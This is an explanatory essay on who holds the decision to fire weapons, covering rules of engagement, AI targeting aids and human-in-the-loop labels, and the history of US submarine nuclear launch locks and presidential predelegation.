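# Human control of the decision to fire: who holds it, and why it has stayed with people

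## What it means for a person to make the decision to fire

The decision to fire is the last choice that releases a weapon against a particular target or group of targets. Many people usually contribute to it, from the ministers who permit a campaign to the analyst who finds the target and the sailor who closes a switch, and computers now do much of the work in between. Armed forces have mostly kept the last choice with a person, whether the weapon is a single missile or a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear planners have argued since the 1940s over who should make that choice and what locks and procedures should restrict it. People now argue about this for conventional weapons too, because software can find targets faster than people can look at them.

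During the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn court declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported in Schogol (2026), *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That is about one target every three minutes. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day alone, or about one every 86 seconds. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list beforehand. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was making no lethal ones, CNN reported. His statement and Stanley's can both be true,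 but how much Hegseth's tells us about human control depends on what the humans did and at which point in the process they did it.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an American warship is patrolling a strait during a crisis short of war. Its radar picks up something unidentified approaching fast.

The rules of engagement already give the captain permission to fire under certain conditions. These rules are orders from higher command that set out when, and within what limits, US forces may start or continue fighting. The defense secretary approves a standing set. When the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US Army lawyers, was published, that set dated from 2005 and was largely secret. A government may also use the rules to forbid a weapon or a class of target that the law allows, because it wants to keep a crisis from growing or worries about opinion abroad. Certain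 weapons and tactics need approval from the president, the defense secretary or a regional commander. A commander may use any other available weapon without asking first, unless someone has restricted it.

These rules allow a ship to fire on two grounds. The first is the target's status. After the proper authority declares a force hostile, US units may attack any members they identify, except those who are surrendering or too wounded or sick to fight. The second is the target's conduct, meaning a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Nobody has declared a force in the strait hostile, so the captain must judge by conduct alone. The captain does not have to call Washington first. In the released text of the standing rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. But the captain does have to infer intent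 from a track on a screen, and the threat must be "imminent," which under the rules need not mean immediate. On most ships the captain also delegates firing authority to a tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center while on watch.

*JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint targeting doctrine, divides what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. (According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on internal documents, the Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.) Finding means noticing a contact that deserves attention. To fix it, the crew work out what and where it is. They may identify it by sight, by its signals, or by a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Then they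 track it, and if they lose the track they have to fix it again.

The decision to fire is made in the fourth step, confusingly named "target". Officers check the contact against the law, the rules of engagement, the commander's guidance and the list of things nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to anyone nearby and pick a weapon, and then someone with the authority approves or refuses the attack.

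The legal part of that check comes down to three duties on the attacker:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm you expect would be excessive next to the concrete military advantage.
- Precaution: do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

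The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, treats these three duties as the common legal base under the differing AI policies of the United States, Britain and NATO. The United States has, however, entered a formal reservation to the definition of distinction in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine. None of the three duties mentions machines. The law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions, but CNN notes that it sets no explicit limit on where in the process a force may use AI.

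If the officer approves, the order has to reach the people at the weapon, and they have to understand it. *VLS*, a paper on the US Navy's vertical missile launcher, opens with that order: "Batteries released!" Switches can still prevent a launch after the order is given, including one that makes a missile canister safe or live and another that interrupts the launcher's critical functions. The crew keep checking the contact's identity throughout, because it may yet answer the radio or turn away. Until the missile leaves, a spoken order or a switch will stop the attack. Some missiles need guidance from the ship almost to the end, so the crew have a few seconds to make them miss, but they have no such chance with a shell. The last step, assessment, is to see what the weapon hit and decide whether to fire again.

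Planners may spend weeks on these steps when the target is a bridge or a bunker, but a crew may have less than a minute when a missile is coming at their ship. *JP 3-60* allows for a "much abbreviated" approval when one craft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

Software can already carry out nearly every step between detection and launch. The US Navy training manual page *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a ship self-defense system that merges reports from several sensors into one track, identifies and ranks threats, and speeds up the assignment of weapons. It then either recommends engagement to the crew or, in automatic mode, fires. On land, software has advanced furthest in the early steps. Every American regional command uses Maven, a program that combines battlefield data on a digital map, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With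 Focus on Maven* (2026). Ukraine's Avengers software identifies as many as 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Both are decision-support systems, meaning that they make proposals for a person to approve. Aiming is also being automated. In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

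At the top of the process, officials still write the rules of engagement and declare forces hostile. The 2018 doctrine also has a safeguard at lower levels. When a strike might kill civilians, the decision must not rest "solely" on a mechanistic or numeric process, though this wording still allows it to rest mostly on numbers.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about these systems usually sort them by where the human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The phrase is older than the weapons, and a 1965 review for NASA already divided control systems into those with and without a human in the loop, according to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). The ship in the strait can run its engagement in any of the three arrangements now in common use.

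With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the attack. A ship's weapon system, for example, displays its recommendation but cannot launch missiles until an officer approves, and if the officer hesitates too long, the ship is hit.

With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When a missile crew switches to automatic mode, the officer sees much the same display as before, but the system now launches the missile without approval unless the officer stops it.

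When a human is out of the loop, a weapon that has been switched on attacks without anyone approving or supervising the attack. An example would be the same ship in the same automatic mode with nobody at the console.

So one piece of hardware can fall under all three labels. The Pentagon likewise defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this a functional definition because it depends on the human's role rather than the physical machine. Navies have long had weapons that can meet it. The gun described in *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a ship's final defense against cruise missiles, has an automatic and a manual mode. Sari (2026) points out that forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor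 drone fits this pattern, destroying incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept.

"In the loop" also covers more than it seems to. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts "fire and forget" missiles in this category, because a person chose the target, even though the missile steers itself the rest of the way. (American policy does not insist on a human in the loop in any case. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean approval of each shot.)

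The labels have two weaknesses. First, DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop them, argues that which label applies depends on where one draws the loop. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping a distance from the car ahead. The role of the captain who switches the ship to automatic at dawn is just as ambiguous. If the whole watch counts as one decision, the captain made it, but if each incoming missile counts as a separate decision, the captain is supervising at best.

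*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, are they still attacking a group that a person selected, or are they choosing targets themselves? The Pentagon's directive allows a person to select a "specific target group" but does not specify how narrowly the person must define it. In June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

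The other weakness, which matters more for human control, is that a label records a person's approval but not whether the person exercised any judgment. The Cove illustrates this with a commander who receives an AI recommendation at 02:47. An ally supplied the model, and the commander has never met the analysts who built up the picture of the target. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal adviser gets thirty of them. By every definition above, the commander is a human in the loop. The commander might catch an error, given some independent way to check the recommendation, or might simply approve it without exercising judgment.

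### Permission to fire and the power to do it

The loop covers approval to fire, but not whether anyone could physically fire without it. Command systems put at least as much effort into controlling that physical ability. Firing authority is permission, under orders and law, to use a weapon, while the ability to fire is the physical power to release it. A person can have either without the other.

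The captain in the strait has both the authority to fire, under a standing right of self-defense, and the ability, with loaded launchers. The American president has the authority but not the ability. Only the president may order a nuclear launch or rescind the order (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), but the order has to reach the crews who can carry it out, so the authority is useless if communications fail.

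Anyone who guards a loaded weapon between orders is able to fire it but has no authority to, and this is the combination that worries commanders. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* shows how it can go wrong. A console operator told a crewmate that their alert was "real world" without confirmation from the tactical action officer. A sailor went to the launcher, set its switches to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate". He could hear jets taking off overhead, which made the alert seem real. Another operator assigned seven missiles and, when the tactical action officer's order came down, pressed the "firing authorized" button and selected the salvo and the launcher. The sailors removed the physical barriers one after another because they believed that firing had been authorized. Until 1997, crews of American missile submarines were similarly able to launch nuclear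 weapons without authority, because they were required to have an order but did not need a code from outside.

Navies reduce this risk by leaving some of the steps needed to fire incomplete. One US Navy training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a posture in which the crew have installed the firing devices and may have set the system to engage automatically, but the ship still cannot shoot until operators take further steps.

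A thief who steals a nuclear weapon may have neither the authority nor the ability to fire it. Some American weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon inert until someone enters a code from higher command.

### The always/never dilemma

Any command system must ensure that a weapon always works when the proper authority orders it and never works otherwise. Locks of this kind serve the second demand. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, and Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, explained to the US Senate why it is especially acute for nuclear forces. If an enemy believes that a clever first strike would leave the arsenal unusable, it has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could set off a chain of retaliation.

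Guarding against unauthorized use often makes it harder to ensure that a weapon can be fired when ordered, and vice versa. A lock protects against thieves and rogue officers, but if an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the code, a loyal crew with a working weapon cannot fire it. Feaver says such a system fails "impotent", when its designers wanted it only to fail safe. Predelegation, which gives a lower commander advance permission to use weapons under stated conditions, removes that weakness, because an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders. But more people can then start a nuclear war, and one of them may be confused or wrong. The leader has also approved an attack "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used", as a chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* puts it.

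Some safeguards interfere with the intended use of a weapon less than others. American warheads contain sensors that block detonation unless the warhead has gone through the sequence of spin, gravity and change in altitude of a real delivery. This stops an accidentally dropped bomb from exploding and should rarely get in the way of an intended detonation. Safeguards that make a crew wait for somebody else interfere more.

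Tight controls can also backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent workarounds to do their jobs. If the commanders don't know about these workarounds, a rule meant to prevent unauthorized use leaves them with a false picture of who can fire. This is partly why Feaver ranks the locks below the procedures for handling the codes, and both below the reliability of the people involved.

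The crew of the ship in the strait face a small version of the same dilemma each time they choose a mode. Manual mode protects an airliner that has strayed off course, but it takes seconds that the crew may not have if the contact is a cruise missile. Automatic mode responds faster to a missile but puts the airliner at greater risk. Feaver holds that nuclear command has no single best setting, because the right balance changes with the threat and the technology. The same is true on the ship, where the captain may want manual mode under a busy air route and automatic mode an hour later.

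## How American submarine crews lost the ability to launch without an outside code

American missile submarines began patrolling in November 1960 (Arkin and Norris, *Nuclear Alert After the Cold War*, 1993), and until 1 October 1997 their crews had on board everything they needed to fire. The crews of land-based Minuteman missiles, however, had needed an unlock code from outside since 1977, according to Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer and later a persistent critic of American launch procedures.

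Before the outside code was introduced, no lock controlled from outside the submarine would have stopped a launch if enough of the crew had gone along, out of malice or by mistake. Several other officers held keys to the firing circuit, so a captain could not have started a nuclear war alone, although retellings often suggest otherwise. Captains also never had permission to launch on their own authority. In 1984 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, wrote in a memo that "under no circumstances" could a submarine commander fire nuclear weapons without specific authorization from the president or the president's successor. John Weinstein, then a Navy official working on nuclear strategy, quotes the memo in an article for the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters.

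Many people's idea of how submarine launches work comes from the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*. In it, a captain believes he has a valid order to launch, while his executive officer, the second in command, suspects that the order no longer stands and is ready to mutiny. The film ends with a caption reassuring viewers that submarines will get new codes. About a year after the codes arrived, Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who managed work on nuclear weapon safety at the Applied Physics Laboratory, wrote a rebuttal, also titled *Crimson Tide*, for the Naval Submarine League. It is the fullest public account of what changed. Lyman objects that launch procedures never worked the way the film shows. The new codes would not have settled the dispute in the film either. If the captain's order was genuine, the code would have come with it, and the crew could not have learned from a lock that the president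 had since changed course.

### The order and the people who checked it

American nuclear forces launch when they receive a coded order called an emergency action message. One message has to serve submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, because the president might have time to approve only one before enemy warheads arrive. It also has to be short enough to get through and impossible to misread. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives its length as half a tweet. Crews decode it to learn which forces are to fire, at which countries and targets, and when.

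Before October 1997, according to Lyman, the crew put such a message through four tests. Its format had to be exact, and every part of it had to decode properly. It also had to contain a value that matched, bit for bit, a sealed authenticator kept in a safe that no one could open alone. Finally, the crew had to judge whether the message made sense in the circumstances.

If it passed, the captain announced over the ship's loudspeakers that "the release of nuclear weapons has been directed." The executive officer made a similar announcement over a separate telephone circuit. The sailors who ran the missiles could act only after hearing both. The Navy uses different words for drills and test launches, so sailors never hear the real sentence during them.

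The keys were in different hands too. A 1986 Navy memo that Weinstein summarizes gives the arrangement. Only a two-person team could get at the keys that locked the fire control system, which aims the missiles and prepares them for launch. The captain alone had the keys to the launcher system, and the weapons officer alone controlled the firing key. The two-person team authenticated the message, and the captain and executive officer each did so independently. The same people checked which missiles the message released and at what targets, and the captain could halt the launch at any point. (Lyman adds a key for the captain's indicator panel, which the crew stored in the safe with the authenticator. It is not clear how this one fits into the memo's list.)

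All of these safeguards depended on people. If the authenticator didn't match, the rules required the crew to stop, but the mismatch didn't lock any switch or block access to any key.

Most of the people required for a launch never see the order, though Navy officers liked to cite their number as a safeguard. They act on two announcements, and they have trained for years to do so promptly. By the memo's description, only the captain, the executive officer and the two-person team can tell for themselves whether a message is genuine. A fraudulent launch would therefore have needed perhaps five or six knowing participants, including whoever copies messages in the radio room, and many honest sailors unaware of the fraud.

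Five or six is still a lot of people willing to start a nuclear war, particularly in a service that screens them beforehand and watches them afterward, but it is considerably fewer than a whole crew. A forged message good enough to fool those five or six could have caused a launch with no conspirators on board. Honest crews do make mistakes of this kind with lesser weapons, as in the missile mishap that Naval Safety Command studied.

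### The Navy's case against a lock

The argument over locks at sea began in the late 1970s, according to Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, who had run the Navy staff's office for nuclear warfare. In the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, a reply to Lyman, Holland recalls that advocates of land-based missiles raised it first and academics took it up later. He notes pointedly that the most eloquent of the academics had served with Air Force weapons, which fits Blair. Harvard's Kennedy School held a conference on the subject in February 1986. Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game on whether missile submarines would survive an attack, read the draft minutes. He warned in a letter to the Naval Submarine League that critics were organizing to put permissive action links on Trident, the newest submarine missile system.

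Money influenced both sides of the dispute. Miller observed that the better Trident performed, the larger its share of the budget for nuclear deterrence. Weinstein suspected that people who doubted the submarines' safeguards wanted fewer missiles at sea and relatively more on land and on bombers. Holland went further, arguing that those who still worry about unauthorized launches really want nuclear disarmament. Some do, including Blair, who closes the opening section of *Loose cannons* by calling for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. But a critic's motive for pointing out a flaw doesn't affect whether the flaw exists.

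The Navy mainly argued that a lock would be redundant. Lyman explains that the Air Force needed one because two people in a launch center, or a pilot and co-pilot, might otherwise start a war on their own. A submarine launch is too complicated for two people to carry out. Holland describes the opponents as people who "believe that mechanical interlocks are superior to personal ones" and worries that locks lead everyone to undervalue selection, training and procedure. Miller invoked "special trust and confidence", a phrase from the commission that every American officer receives. An officer brought up on that phrase could see a lock on the captain's weapons as an accusation.

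The other argument was about reliability. The Navy held that locks would weaken the missiles' power to deter an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). A submarine that never receives its code can't fire, and getting any message to a submarine is hard. In a 1988 debate published by the U.S. Naval Institute, one writer called the communication links "few, fragile, and one-way". Very low frequency radio, the main channel, reaches only about 30 feet into seawater, so a submerged boat has to slow down and trail a long antenna near the surface. The big transmitters ashore would not last long in a nuclear war, leaving a handful of relay aircraft that need fuel, oil, rested crews and intact runways.

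Most of this objection to locks would apply even without them. A captain who received no message had no permission to fire, with or without a lock. If the code travels inside the order, whatever destroys the code has usually destroyed the order as well, so an obedient crew loses nothing more by having a lock.

The Navy was in a weak position to press the point anyway, because it was defending its communications as reliable, and if they were, the code would get through. Holland answered in the same 1988 debate that a submarine on alert is in constant contact with the national command, and that it starts to receive a launch message before the message reaches the land-based crews. Weinstein added that an agency outside the Navy evaluated communications on every patrol and had found them virtually unbroken for two decades.

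The lock still has drawbacks. A crew could receive a valid order and then find that the lock had jammed or that someone ashore had set it wrongly. And an enemy planning to destroy Washington and the transmitters at once would no longer have to fear that a submarine might fire back without orders. That fear may have helped deter an attack, though the Navy could hardly say so in public, since the Chief of Naval Operations had sworn that crews would never fire without orders.

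Delay was a smaller problem at sea than on land. In Holland's account, submarines are valuable because they survive a first strike, so they need not hurry, and he joked that a planned first strike "could be executed by mail". A Minuteman crew could lose their missiles during a minute spent opening a lock, but the same delay would matter little on a hidden submarine.

By 1990 people who wanted locks could point out that the Navy was the only service without permissive action links on its nuclear weapons. Barry Blechman, who directed a Washington research center on security policy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy had "absolutely no excuse". Some experts worried less about the big submarines than about the nuclear cruise missiles the Navy was putting on many smaller ships, where more sailors could get at them.

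### The Kirkpatrick commission

In February 1990 Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed a "fail-safe review" of American and Soviet safeguards. The name came from a 1962 novel in which an American bomber that can't be called back sets off a nuclear exchange. Nunn reasoned that political changes in Eastern Europe had reduced the danger of deliberate war but not the danger of an accidental or unauthorized launch. He wanted experts who were not responsible for the weapons to run the review, and he threatened to set one up through the Senate if the Pentagon refused.

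Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a committee chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, with retired Admiral R. L. J. Long as deputy chairman. Lyman and most others call the committee the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission. It delivered its final report in 1992, and the government has released only a heavily redacted version.

NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) sets out what is public. (Nunn later co-founded NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative.) Cheney asked the committee whether the command system could meet both demands of the always/never dilemma, and whether coded control devices on sea-based nuclear weapons were desirable and feasible. The committee heard from authorities outside government, had a team attack its conclusions, and took account of dissent within its study groups. Its technology group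 considered cryptographic electronic locks for every nuclear weapon system at sea, a more thorough measure than the one the Navy eventually adopted.

The committee also studied devices to destroy missiles after launch. Nunn had badly wanted these, but the Air Force and Navy had resisted, arguing that an enemy might learn to trigger them. Little of the committee's advice on these devices has become public. Blair wrote in Time in 2010 (*Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*) that the land-based missiles had no self-destruct mechanism and that nobody could recall them, which means every safeguard on those missiles has to work before launch.

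Lyman reports few recommendations for submarines. The one dramatic recommendation was that the Navy lock a critical component of the launch system in a safe on board, withhold the combination from the crew, and have someone outside the submarine supply it when the president authorized a launch.

Cheney endorsed the findings and directed the services to comply. In September 1994 President Clinton's defense secretary, William Perry, announced the results of a general review of nuclear forces, which recommended coded control devices on all American nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", by 1997. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994), Perry attributed the changes to the end of the Cold War and to the smaller part nuclear weapons now played in American security. Clinton then issued a directive that, among other things, turned Cheney's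 letter into a presidential order, which the Navy would have found much harder to ignore.

Perry's explanation omits that the submarines' share of the arsenal was growing while the arsenal as a whole shrank. President George H. W. Bush had taken bombers and the older Minuteman missiles off alert in September 1991. Arkin and Norris found from Navy records that the submarine fleet made up for this by spending more time at sea, 58 percent of the year in 1992 against 40 to 47 percent in the 1970s and 1980s. The admiral commanding the Atlantic submarines said in June 1992 that they "now shoulder more" of the country's strategic deterrence. The one strategic force without an outside code was becoming the one the country relied on most. The Navy had also stopped routinely deploying its shorter-range nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles that had worried experts in 1990, so by 1994 the problem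 was limited to the missile submarines.

### The key in the safe

The Navy office responsible for submarine missiles had to add a lock to a system designed without one. Lyman lists the requirements. The lock was not allowed to delay a launch, make the missiles less reliable, or lengthen the emergency action message. Crews still had to be able to test and maintain the system at sea, fire test missiles from a submarine also carrying armed ones, and jettison a damaged missile in an emergency. The lock had to work with both types of Trident missile without altering any equipment that the United States shared with Britain, which had bought the newer type and was not part of the program.

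The key to the captain's indicator panel had been in the same safe as the authenticator, where two authorized people on board could reach it. The engineers moved the key to a new safe whose combination nobody on board knows, without changing the missiles or launchers.

The new safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one will open it, so a single jammed lock cannot disarm the submarine. If someone sets the combination wrongly, however, both locks will be wrong. A team from shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it, so no member learns the whole.

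When an order comes, the crew work out the combination from an unlock value in the emergency action message. Lyman calls this the "PAL value", which suggests that the same value opens the locks on other American weapons. That would explain how the Navy avoided lengthening the message. The National Security Agency helped to design the method, but Lyman gives no further details because they are secret. While some of the crew derive the combination, others continue preparing for launch, so the extra step should add little or no time.

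Blair's timeline of a launch under attack supports this. Land-based missiles leave their silos two to nine minutes after the Pentagon sends the order. Submarines begin firing after 15 to 22 minutes, because they first have to rise to a depth of about 150 feet and spin up the gyroscopes in the missiles' guidance systems. The crew has to open the safe well before then, but that isn't the slowest step.

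The Navy installed the safes across the fleet in the summer of 1997 and brought the system fully into force on 1 October. NTI, working from secondary sources, dates the change only to "1996 or 1997". Lyman's account is more precise and comes from someone in the field. During the first year, crews used the system in exercises and test launches, and it worked as intended.

Lyman insists that this is use control and not a permissive action link. Use control means any device or procedure that stops people who hold a nuclear weapon from using it without outside release. A permissive action link is one kind, a lock on the individual weapon or launcher. A submarine's warheads and launch tubes have no such lock. The Navy has only withheld a part that the launch system needs. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual, uses the terms in much the same way. It lists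 permissive action links among the features of a warhead and treats storing a critical component until a launch order arrives as a separate method.

The crew can't fire until a code arrives, whether the code opens a safe aboard the submarine or a lock built into the warhead. The difference matters most if somebody steals a warhead, because a built-in lock goes with it, while a safe on the submarine no longer protects it. The difference may also matter if a crew is determined to fire without the code, since a submarine goes to sea for 60 or 70 days with tools and skilled technicians on board. The Navy doesn't discuss how long the steel safe would hold out, or whether the crew could bypass the panel altogether. Under the Pentagon's definition of use control, such measures need only "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

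### Forged orders, honest mistakes and rogue crews

Lyman gives two reasons why the Navy accepted the lock in the 1990s after successfully resisting it for years. First, with the Cold War over, the commission was willing to have the submarine force "stand a little further back in the fox-hole" if that reduced the risk of war and left a credible force. Second, the lock makes the crew surer of their orders. Separate organizations create the sealed authenticator and the unlock combination and distribute them by independent routes, and the two come together only at the top of the command system. A forger would need both. When the authenticator matches and the safe opens, the captain has two independent signs that the order is real.

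Lyman points out that neither reason has anything to do with stopping a rogue crew. He writes that the commission examined that fear and judged it as fallacious as it had been during the Cold War. Outsiders can't check this because much of the commission's report is still secret, and NTI's summary of the public parts doesn't mention rogue crews.

The fear of a forged order, at least, had some basis. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), first published in the New York Times and later in Asharq Al-Awsat, Blair reports that the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s that outside hackers could have gained control of the radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Alarmed, the Navy redesigned its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order unless they could verify it through a second source. Blair bases this account on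 interviews with military officials and cites no document.

The episode fits Lyman's explanation, but it can't have prompted the commission's advice, which came several years earlier. It may have made the Navy more eager to follow that advice. Blair's "second source" may also be a separate procedure rather than the safe. Even with control of the transmitter, the hackers could not have forged an order without a valid authenticator. Such secrets sometimes leak. Blair writes in Time that in 1993 unauthorized people aboard an airborne command post had access to a book of unlock codes because its custodian had handled it carelessly. Leaks like this are a good reason to require two secrets that travel by different routes.

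Even so, Lyman's account does not quite explain the design. If the commission had wanted only to make crews surer of their orders, it could have given them a second sealed authenticator, from a different organization, to compare with the first. That would have left the crew with every key, but the commission chose to take one away. The missing key matters only to a crew without a real order, whether they mean to start a war or have mistaken a drill for the real thing.

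Official documents support the same explanation. Cheney's charge to the committee included "assurance against unauthorized use" alongside reliable execution. The Pentagon manual, published ten months before the new system took effect, gives the purpose of use control as preventing deliberate launches except when "directed by competent authority". That purpose covers a launch by a rogue crew, which would be deliberate but not directed.

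Probably both accounts are partly true. The commission may well have thought a mutinous crew too improbable to worry about and still recommended a device that would stop one. The Navy had defended the honor of its crews for two decades, so it could much more easily accept a lock that protected them from forgers than one that protected the country from them. Only Lyman's reading lets the Navy change its mind without having been wrong. The device works the same way whichever reason the commission found more persuasive. A mistaken crew seems more likely than either a forger or a mutineer, though neither side has discussed that possibility much in public.

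### Where the power went

The crew gave up the ability to launch without outside help, but they can still refuse to launch. Nobody ashore can fire a submarine's missiles, and even a correct combination will not launch them if the captain declines to announce the release of weapons. People ashore gained the ability to prevent a launch, which can happen if the staff who hold the unlock value withhold it or if the team that sets the combination gets it wrong.

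So the system now depends more on the people who hold the launch codes, and the president is not one of them. In *Loose cannons*, Blair explains that the military has always held the codes, and that during the Cold War commanders spread them widely so that retaliation would remain possible if Washington was destroyed. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also authorized senior officers in advance to launch in that situation. Blair reports, and Perry confirmed to him, that President Clinton and Secretary Perry quietly withdrew most of this authority in about 1993 but let the officers who lost it keep the codes.

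The combination that had worried people about submarine crews now exists at command posts. An officer there who misused the codes could send an order that passes every test on every submarine, and the safe would open. Blair writes that as a missile officer he could not have told whether a valid order came from the president or from someone else with the codes. A command post could also send a launch order by mistake. Blair knows of an exercise in which the headquarters of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, mistakenly passed on an exercise launch order as a real one.

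None of this makes the lock a bad idea. A command post has far more superiors, colleagues and telephones within reach than a submarine under radio silence, so someone there is more likely to question a strange order. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair himself lists it among the virtues of the American system that launch authority rests with the president instead of the military. He worries more that the president can then order a launch for bad reasons and nobody below has the standing to refuse, a problem the safe does not address and was never meant to.

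The outside code may even have slightly weakened one check, the crew's own judgment of whether an order makes sense in the circumstances. Before 1997, crews had to make that judgment with one matching code to reassure them. They now have two, from independent sources. Lyman counts the extra confidence as a gain, and it does help against forged orders. But the codes can prove only that an order is authentic, and a captain with two independent proofs of that has less reason to wonder whether the order is sane.

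The Navy never handed any part of the decision to a machine. The safe does not evaluate the order, choose the target or fire the missiles. A person ashore formats the message, and people on board decode it, compare the authenticator and work out the combination. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, two senior officers then take the firing key from the safe. In 2015 the Navy let a television crew film a simulated launch of three missiles aboard the USS *Pennsylvania*. Sagalyn (2015), in *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war*, describes the weapons officer, a lieutenant, holding a black trigger that looks like a joystick; the trigger for real launches is red.

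## How other nuclear forces have divided the power to launch

The safe that the US Navy installed in 1997 works only if somebody ashore survives to send the combination. A government that doubts anyone will survive must give permission in advance, leave the crew able to fire without help, or do both. The United States did both for part of the Cold War, and Britain apparently still does. The Soviet Navy did something similar in October 1962, although the people who were there disagree about what the captains were allowed to do.

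### Eisenhower's advance permission

In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower first approved instructions for using nuclear weapons against an air attack on US territory, when there might be no time to find the president. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for a few top commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

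Historians had known of the arrangement since the early 1980s, but documentary proof came only in 1998, with *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets government records declassified. Burr (2001) published the instructions themselves in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Some passages remained blacked out, apparently because the Pentagon said they concerned war plans still in effect.

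A commander's freedom to act depended on the target. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, described the rules in a September 1964 summary, which the National Security Archive published later in 1998. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against bombers in the upper atmosphere, or against submarines on the high seas that were about to launch missiles at the United States. Eisenhower thought using them so far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter."

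If the Soviet Union attacked the United States, a commander had to "make every effort" to reach the president, short of losing his own forces while he tried. If nobody could reach the president, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to order an attack on Soviet territory. A commander whose forces came under attack overseas could use nuclear weapons on the attackers, but not on the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack. This restriction was meant to keep a battle over a place like Berlin from automatically becoming a general nuclear war. It would have worked only if Moscow held back too, and it fit poorly with the first American nuclear war plans, which called for a massive attack at the outset.

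The instructions for overseas forces mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. As Burr points out, if Soviet and allied armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons, without hearing from the president. Eisenhower had reservations about this. But NATO then planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe, so the permission was less unusual than it now seems.

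Eisenhower tried to limit the danger by tightening the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," but conceded that the need for speed might require "greater delegation." He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. That December he worried that these commanders might pass the authority further down without his approval, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe.

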